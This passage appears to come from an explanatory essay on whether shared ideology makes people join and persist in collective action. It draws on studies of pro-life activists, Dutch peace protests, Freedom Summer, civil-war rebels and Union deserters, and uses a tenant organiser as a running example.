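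It may still be hard to inspire people with honest estimates. Nora could tell her neighbours that the campaign has a one in five chance of success, that none of them is likely to make the difference, and that they should join anyway because it is unfair to leave the work to others. That appeal relies on shared values, not false beliefs. She might get more people to come by promising certain victory, but we can't use the model to estimate how many more without evidence about why real people join.

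## What studies of protest movements and armed groups show

When sociologists ask activists how they got involved, many describe an invitation from someone they knew, and some admit that they didn't yet agree with the cause. Organizers may therefore worry too much about what to tell potential recruits. In civil wars, one kind of ideology seems to have helped rebels keep fighting, but it didn't help them win more often.

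### Activists who joined before they agreed

For his book *The Making of Pro-Life Activists*, the sociologist Ziad Munson tested whether the people with the strongest views on abortion are the ones who campaign about it. He recorded the life histories of 82 activists in Boston, Charleston, Oklahoma City and Minneapolis–St Paul, and also interviewed similar people who weren't activists.

*The Accidental Activists* (2010), a review by the political scientist Jon Shields in Christianity Today, reports that only 13 percent of the pro-life activists Munson studied, or about 11 people, had approached a pro-life organisation themselves because of their moral convictions. About half had been ambivalent or pro-choice before they took part. Climate Advocacy Lab's *Actions > Awareness* gives more exact figures, with 23 percent pro-choice and 20 percent undecided when they attended their first event.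 In Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization*, Munson says only that almost one in four had held pro-choice beliefs at some point before joining, so a few of them may have changed their minds before the first event.

Most of these people came because of someone they knew. One woman first went to a legislative hearing on abortion because her doctor, whom she trusted, urged her to. Others went to a rally with a roommate or relative without really knowing what it was about. In a review for Commonweal, the religion scholar Daniel Cere adds that almost all joined at a turning point, such as a move, a divorce, a first child or retirement. People with strong pro-life views and settled lives rarely became activists. Activists usually formed clear beliefs about abortion only after they started taking part. One in five found their religious faith while becoming activists or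 afterward, although many people assume that faith brings activists into the movement.

These figures don't rule out an effect of earlier beliefs, because the activists Munson interviewed were people who had stayed. Suppose 200 convinced opponents of abortion and 1,500 other people go to a first event, and half of the opponents and 5 percent of the others become activists. The movement then has 100 activists who agreed with it from the start and 75 who didn't, so 43 percent joined before they agreed. Yet the convinced opponents were ten times as likely to stay. We can't determine from interviews with activists whether convinced opponents were really ten times as likely to stay or about as likely as everyone else.

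The activists were also recalling what they had believed years earlier. Some may have exaggerated their old doubts because a conversion makes a better story, while others may have forgotten theirs. But faulty memory seems unlikely to account for all the people who said they went along with a friend.

Someone also had to organise the events that these people stumbled into. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join movements, describes an earlier study in which the sociologist Kristin Luker found that pro-life activists had more often sought out the movement, while most pro-choice activists had been recruited by others. *Micromobilization* doesn't reconcile this with Munson's results, but timing may explain the difference, since Luker's book came out in 1984, about a quarter of a century before his. People who start a movement have no one to recruit them, so they may need stronger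 convictions than people who join once it has offices, meetings and members who can invite their friends.

Munson also doubted that the activists shared an ideology even after they had joined. They agreed that abortion was wrong, but some connected this belief with civil rights, some with God's will and others with medical science or the welfare of pregnant women. They worked in four largely separate branches, focused on legislation, protest at clinics, help for pregnant women and public education. Organisations that helped pregnant women often barred their members from direct action.

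Shields objects that these concerns don't conflict, since a person can care about both racial equality and the will of God. He is right, but activists can hold compatible beliefs without sharing them. If one activist joins because of her faith and another because of her politics, they may work together for years without a common view of society.

### Sympathisers who stayed at home

Munson's study mostly starts with people who had already joined and looks back at how they did. Other researchers started with people who agreed with a cause and checked how many acted on it. The table gives three examples from *Micromobilization*.

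| People who agreed | What they could do | Share who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch people who opposed the deployment of cruise missiles | Join a large demonstration | About 5% |
| Residents near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant who shared a local group's goals after the 1979 accident | Take part in the group's activities | 13% |
| Dutch people who intended to sign a petition against the missiles | Sign it | About 70% |

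In a study by Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema, 74 percent of the sample opposed the missiles, but only 4 percent marched. Even if every marcher opposed the missiles, about 95 percent of the opponents stayed at home. Sympathisers were more likely to go if the peace movement had contacted them, they knew others who were going, and they weren't prevented by something like work or illness. They also had to think the march would have some effect. Few expected it to stop the missiles, but they could hope it would push the Dutch government to do more against the nuclear arms race.

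At Three Mile Island, researchers asked people who shared the local group's goals why they hadn't joined. Olson would expect many of them to be free-riding, but only 5 percent said they thought others could do the work, while 26 percent didn't know the organisation existed and 8 percent said nobody had invited them. Some of the rest may have been free-riding without saying so. The 18 percent who mentioned family or personal matters, for instance, may have meant that a meeting wasn't worth an evening away from home. Still, an organiser could have reached about a third of the non-members just by telling them about the group or inviting them.

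Signing the petition was much less demanding, and most of those who planned to sign it did. About 18 percent changed their minds over the following months, and about 15 percent of the rest never got round to signing. People with a weak commitment to the campaign were more likely to drop out, so belief mattered, but so did the people around them. Those who changed their minds tended to lack support from people they knew, and those who still meant to sign but didn't had less contact with people who had signed.

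Freedom Summer is a better test of whether such ties matter when the risks are high. In 1964, civil rights groups recruited students, mostly white and from the North, to spend the summer in Mississippi registering black voters and teaching. White supremacists murdered three of the project's workers that June. About a quarter of the accepted applicants didn't go. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared their application forms with those of the students who went. The two groups had given similar reasons for applying and seemed to share the same values, but the students who went had more close ties to other participants.

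They were also freer to go than most adults. Fewer than 10 percent were married, only 2 percent had children, and most of the few with full-time jobs were teachers who had the summer off. *Micromobilization* reports that 90 percent had already been active in a movement or a civic organisation, a higher share than among those who withdrew. McAdam later returned to the data with Ronnelle Paulsen, and they found that past membership made a difference only if it had given the student a strong identity connected to activism and people close to the student supported that identity.

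Ideology may still have mattered for Freedom Summer. Everybody McAdam studied had volunteered for a dangerous and unpaid summer, so nearly all of them must have been strongly committed to civil rights. If every student in a class has top marks in mathematics, their marks can't explain which of them become engineers, even though engineers need mathematics. McAdam argued that strong beliefs made people willing to go and that their ties to others got them to act on those beliefs.

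### What correlations with intentions can show

Social psychologists have tried to measure these motives more precisely. In 2008, Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues combined the results of more than 60 articles on why people take collective action. A sense of injustice, a belief that the group can succeed and identification with the group each had a medium-sized effect, which by the usual convention means a correlation of about .3. Feeling angry about an injustice predicted action more strongly than merely judging that one existed. In 2021, van Zomeren and Maximilian Agostini published a larger synthesis, which found that moral conviction also predicted collective action.

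A correlation of .3 accounts for 9 percent of the variation in what people say or do. That is quite large for a single motive, and larger than most of the effects of dogmatism in the dot experiments. But many of these studies measured whether people *intended* to protest. Van Stekelenburg, Anikina and colleagues (2013), in *From Correlation to Causation*, warn that intentions and actual participation are at best moderately correlated. Laboratory studies that record behaviour often measure an easy, safe act, such as signing a petition.

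Measuring people's intention to protest instead of whether they protest can make a motive look more important than it is. Suppose moral conviction correlates at .3 with intending to protest, and intending to protest correlates at .4 with protesting. If conviction affects behaviour only through intentions, its correlation with protesting will be .3 × .4 = .12, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in protesting. The Dutch march suggests that a very large share of the people who agree with a protest may not join it.

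The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Surveys may find that activists identify more strongly with their group and feel more outraged than other people because those feelings led them to join. Munson's activists show that people can also acquire such feelings by taking part. Experiments can settle the direction by creating a feeling first and measuring the response afterwards, although a brief, invented injustice may not affect people the way a real one does.

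van Stekelenburg and colleagues found a way to measure people's motives before a real protest began. They surveyed residents of a newly built Dutch neighbourhood within about a month of their arrival, and again two months later. In between, the city allowed a mosque to hold services in a community building, and some residents protested. Their results matched the basic findings of earlier surveys and experiments, but the size of a resident's social network, which is hard to vary in a laboratory, turned out to be especially important.

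None of the predictors in these studies is quite the same as an ideology. A resident may be furious about the community building because of a general view of Islam and Dutch society, or because nobody consulted her and she is worried about parking. Either would count as a sense of injustice. The syntheses are therefore good evidence that grievances, group loyalty and moral feeling lead people to protest, but they don't show how often these come from a shared ideology.

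### Revolutionary rebels in civil wars

Joining an armed rebellion is far more dangerous than joining a march, so it is a harder test of how strongly an ideology can influence people. *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars* (Balcells and Kalyvas, 2025) compared 178 civil wars fought between 1944 and 2016. In 41 of them, the main rebel group declared at the outset that it was Marxist or wanted a socialist revolution. The other 137 included wars led by nationalists, Islamists and many other groups.

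Balcells and Kalyvas expected the revolutionary socialists to be unusually effective. In their movements, a party typically controlled the army, and political officers worked alongside military commanders. The movements taught their doctrine to fighters and civilians, and set up courts, clinics and schools in the areas they controlled. Civilians who benefited from these could provide recruits, food and information. The rebels also shared a doctrine of guerrilla war that Mao Zedong first set out in the 1930s and that activists from other countries studied and revised.

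The table shows how they fought and how their wars ended. The outcomes cover the 157 wars for which Balcells and Kalyvas had this information.

| | Revolutionary socialist rebels | Other rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Fought a guerrilla war | 83% | 45% |
| Rebels won | 25% | 24% |
| Neither side won | 25% | 25% |
| Government won | 50% | 51% |

The socialists' wars lasted longer. At any given time, they were 33 to 44 percent less likely to end than other wars, depending on which other factors Balcells and Kalyvas adjusted for. If a war's chance of ending stays constant, a conflict that would otherwise last six years would last about nine to eleven.

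The socialists' wars were also deadlier. Before any adjustment, about three times as many people died in battle as in other wars. Adjusting for foreign support to each side reduced this to about two and a half times. When Balcells and Kalyvas also adjusted for how long the wars lasted, the socialists' wars were still nearly twice as deadly, but that estimate was less certain, and with a full set of adjustments it was no longer statistically significant. Much of the additional killing therefore happened because these wars lasted longer.

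But the socialists won no more often. The comparison includes only 40 of their wars, so a real advantage or disadvantage of around 15 percentage points is still possible. A revolutionary ideology is unlikely, though, to have come close to doubling the rebels' chance of victory.

The effect of the ideology is also hard to separate from that of the Cold War. The socialists fought 37 of their 41 wars between 1944 and 1990, when both superpowers were paying for wars abroad. Balcells and Kalyvas did not control for the period in their main estimates because it was closely related to the type of rebel. Some of the difference in duration may therefore be due to other features of those decades.

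Comparisons within the same war avoid this problem. In the 1970s, two movements fought for Eritrea's independence from Ethiopia, with similar forces and no foreign backers. The revolutionary one, the Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF), redistributed land, replaced village administrations with local committees and taught people to read. Its more moderate rival did not build institutions on this scale. When the two fought each other, the EPLF drove its rival out of Eritrea. Communists in Yugoslavia and Greece similarly outgrew their non-communist rivals during the Second World War, although Britain at first supported both sides.

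These cases fit the theory well, but there are only three of them. Balcells and Kalyvas also point out that most revolutionary socialist groups that took up arms failed before they could fight a long war, so the groups in the comparison of 178 wars had already got much further than most.

### Was it the ideology or the foreign money?

The Soviet Union, China and Cuba gave weapons and training to many of these movements. A rebel leader could have claimed to be a Marxist just to get this support, and the support might then explain why his war lasted so long.

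Balcells and Kalyvas found that these wars were still longer after adjusting for foreign support to each side. They also looked at 12 groups that seem to have received nothing from any communist country, including the Shining Path in Peru and the Maoists in Nepal. All but one had the same disciplined organisation and put the same effort into mobilising civilians. Rebels could therefore organise this way without communist money, but we can't tell from these cases how many would have tried, because a group that needed the money and didn't get it may have collapsed too early to be on the list.

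Groups that lost their funding provide better evidence. The Soviet Union had supported the EPLF, but switched sides after communist officers took power in Ethiopia in 1974. If the EPLF had adopted Marxism only to please Moscow, it now had little reason to remain Marxist. It kept its ideology and its methods anyway, and eventually won the war.

The end of the Cold War tested many groups at once in a similar way. In 1989, 25 revolutionary socialist groups were fighting in 20 countries. About 44 percent later made peace, but most of the others were still fighting in 1996, and 16 percent were still fighting in 2018. Of those active in 1996, just over half still openly called themselves revolutionary socialists. The rest had dropped the label, so outside funding may have mattered more to some movements than to others. Groups that had always funded themselves were also more likely to keep fighting.

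### Why fighting harder didn't bring more victories

Balcells and Kalyvas had expected the socialists to win more often. They argue that this didn't happen because a rebel movement that plans to abolish private property frightens people who own a lot of it. Wealthy families who would normally resist a tax increase may accept one to pay for an army. Foreign governments may help the state, which may also start providing services in places it had neglected. During its war with the Shining Path, for example, Peru sent more officials and public services to districts that the rebels controlled or contested.

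If this is right, states that survived a war against revolutionary socialists should have become stronger than states that survived other rebellions. Balcells and Kalyvas found that they did, on two measures of a state's ability to govern. The result held when they adjusted for how strong the state had been before the war and how long the war had lasted. But it rests on only 52 wars for one measure and 40 for the other. They also proposed the explanation after their original prediction had failed, and they describe it as a conjecture that needs more research.

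There may also be a simpler reason. In most of the estimates, revolutionary socialists were more likely to fight states that were already relatively strong when the war began. Their ideology might therefore have made them more effective, since they won about as often as other rebels despite facing stronger opponents. Both explanations could be true, because a strong state is also better able to respond.

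### Loyalty to the cause and loyalty to comrades

Comparing whole wars can't show why any particular person keeps fighting. In 2003, the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn studied that question using the records of more than 30,000 Union soldiers in the American Civil War. Pay was low and often late, the risk of death was high, and the army caught and punished few deserters. Olson's theory would predict that many men would desert, but only about one in ten did.

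Costa and Kahn studied which soldiers were most likely to desert. They couldn't interview the men about their beliefs, so they used indirect signs, such as how strongly a man's home county had supported Abraham Lincoln. Men from places that supported the cause were less likely to desert, but the make-up of a man's company mattered more. Soldiers were more loyal when they served with men of a similar age, occupation and birthplace.

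This fits the evidence on protest, where people were more likely to act when their friends did. But the comparison probably understates the effect of ideology somewhat. The records show exactly who served in each company, while a county's vote is a poor guide to what an individual soldier believed, and a badly measured cause usually looks weaker than it is. Many soldiers had also volunteered, so the men who cared least about the Union may never have enlisted.

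### Groups with few true believers

Leaders can find an ideology useful whether or not they believe in it. *Ideology in civil war* (Gutiérrez Sanín and Wood, 2014) points out that an armed group has to turn recruits with very different motives into a unit, decide which goals come first, and get fighters to follow orders when no commander is watching. A shared doctrine can help with all three. Gutiérrez Sanín and Wood call the study of such uses the "weak programme".

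Their "strong programme" studies people who act on an ideology because they think it is right. The best evidence that people do this comes from groups that give up an advantage. If rebels could frighten a village into obedience by killing a few of its people but refuse because their ideology forbids it, the ideology isn't just a tool for winning.

Leader Maynard thinks neither programme is enough. If nobody believes in an ideology, it is unclear why appealing to it would work. But sincere belief can't explain everything either, because ideologies seem to have large effects on conflicts even though researchers usually find few committed ideologues among the fighters. He calls this the macro–micro paradox. To resolve it, he argues that an ideology can affect what people do in four ways.

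| Mechanism | How the person relates to the ideology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Believes in it and cares about it for its own sake | Soviet leaders who relied on communist principles even in secret meetings |
| Adoption | Sincerely accepts it, but because of a friend, a group or a grievance | A recruit who follows friends into a jihadist group and takes on its beliefs |
| Conformity | Goes along with what others expect, whatever she privately thinks | Many of the people who carried out Nazi and Khmer Rouge killings |
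| Instrumentalisation | Uses it to get something else | Hmong fighters who sought American help as anti-communists in Laos, while others allied with the communists in Thailand |

Suppose sixty tenants in Nora's block go on a rent strike. Six believe that tenants everywhere should unite against landlords, and another fourteen have come to agree because they trust Nora. Thirty are striking because their neighbours are, and ten want the free legal advice that strikers get. If the first six had blamed the planning rules instead of landlords, the other fifty-four might have collected signatures for a petition. The ideology of those six would have determined what all sixty did, although few of the sixty cared much about it.

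People who take up an ideology for other reasons can also come to believe in it. Fidel Castro tied his government to communism some months after taking power in Cuba in 1959, largely because of what he could gain from it, but Cuba's leaders later came to believe in it sincerely. Munson's activists seem to have changed in a similar way, first wanting to please a friend and later holding firm convictions. Leader Maynard suspects that people who merely adopt an ideology are more willing to compromise and quicker to leave after a defeat than people who are committed to it, but researchers have hardly tested this.

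An ideology can outlast most people's belief in it. By the 1980s, few Soviet citizens seem to have believed in official communism, but most still behaved as it required because they expected everyone else to. Once Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms weakened that expectation, the system quickly collapsed. A movement that relies mainly on conformity may look strong until its members discover how many others have stopped believing.

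The theory explains how a few believers can influence a large group, but it is almost too flexible. Someone who fights because he believes, because his friends do, because he was ordered to or because he wants a promotion can count as evidence that ideology influenced him. To show that ideology mattered, researchers have to find that people in similar situations behaved differently because their groups' ideologies had different content.

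There is some evidence that ideology can restrain armed groups from attacking civilians. Many Marxist rebel groups seem to have avoided large attacks on them. Frelimo in Mozambique and the MPLA in Angola were both averse to such attacks at first, but this aversion weakened after independence, as their leaders' commitment faded and they recruited more opportunists to fight new rebels. The timing suggests that ideology had influenced how they treated civilians. But both movements were also now governing countries and fighting different enemies, which could have changed their behaviour too.

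### Necessary, sufficient or helpful?

Sharing an ideology is not enough to make people act together. The Dutch opponents of the missiles shared only an opinion on one issue, so their absence from the march is weaker evidence of this than it seems. But the Freedom Summer applicants had much deeper commitments, and about a quarter of those accepted still didn't go. Members of revolutionary socialist groups shared a full ideology, yet most of these groups failed to build a lasting insurgency.

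Whether a movement needs an ideology depends on who has to hold it. Individual members don't need one to join, since many of Munson's activists started without a firm view on abortion. A large and lasting movement also doesn't seem to need a shared picture of society, if Munson is right that the activists agreed on little besides abortion. But none of these studies includes a movement whose founders had no ideology. The rebels whom Balcells and Kalyvas compared with the socialists had ideologies too, such as nationalism or Islamism, so the comparison shows what one kind of ideology adds but can't show what happens without any.

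The evidence that ideology can help is strongest when people must take large risks for a long time. Union soldiers from places that supported the cause deserted less, and the Eritrean People's Liberation Front outlasted a rival with similar resources. For a single march, members who ask their friends to come probably help more than ideology does. A tenant organizer could get more tenants to come by giving each supporter three doors to knock on than by persuading supporters of a complete theory of landlords.

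An ideology that helps people mobilise may still not help them get what they want. Revolutionary socialist rebels fought wars that lasted several years longer and killed more people than those of other armed groups. They won one time in four, as the other groups did, so a rebel who joined because he was sure that history was on his side had no better chance of victory. The rebels' commitment can even provoke the resistance that defeats them, if a frightened opponent responds by raising taxes and sending more troops.
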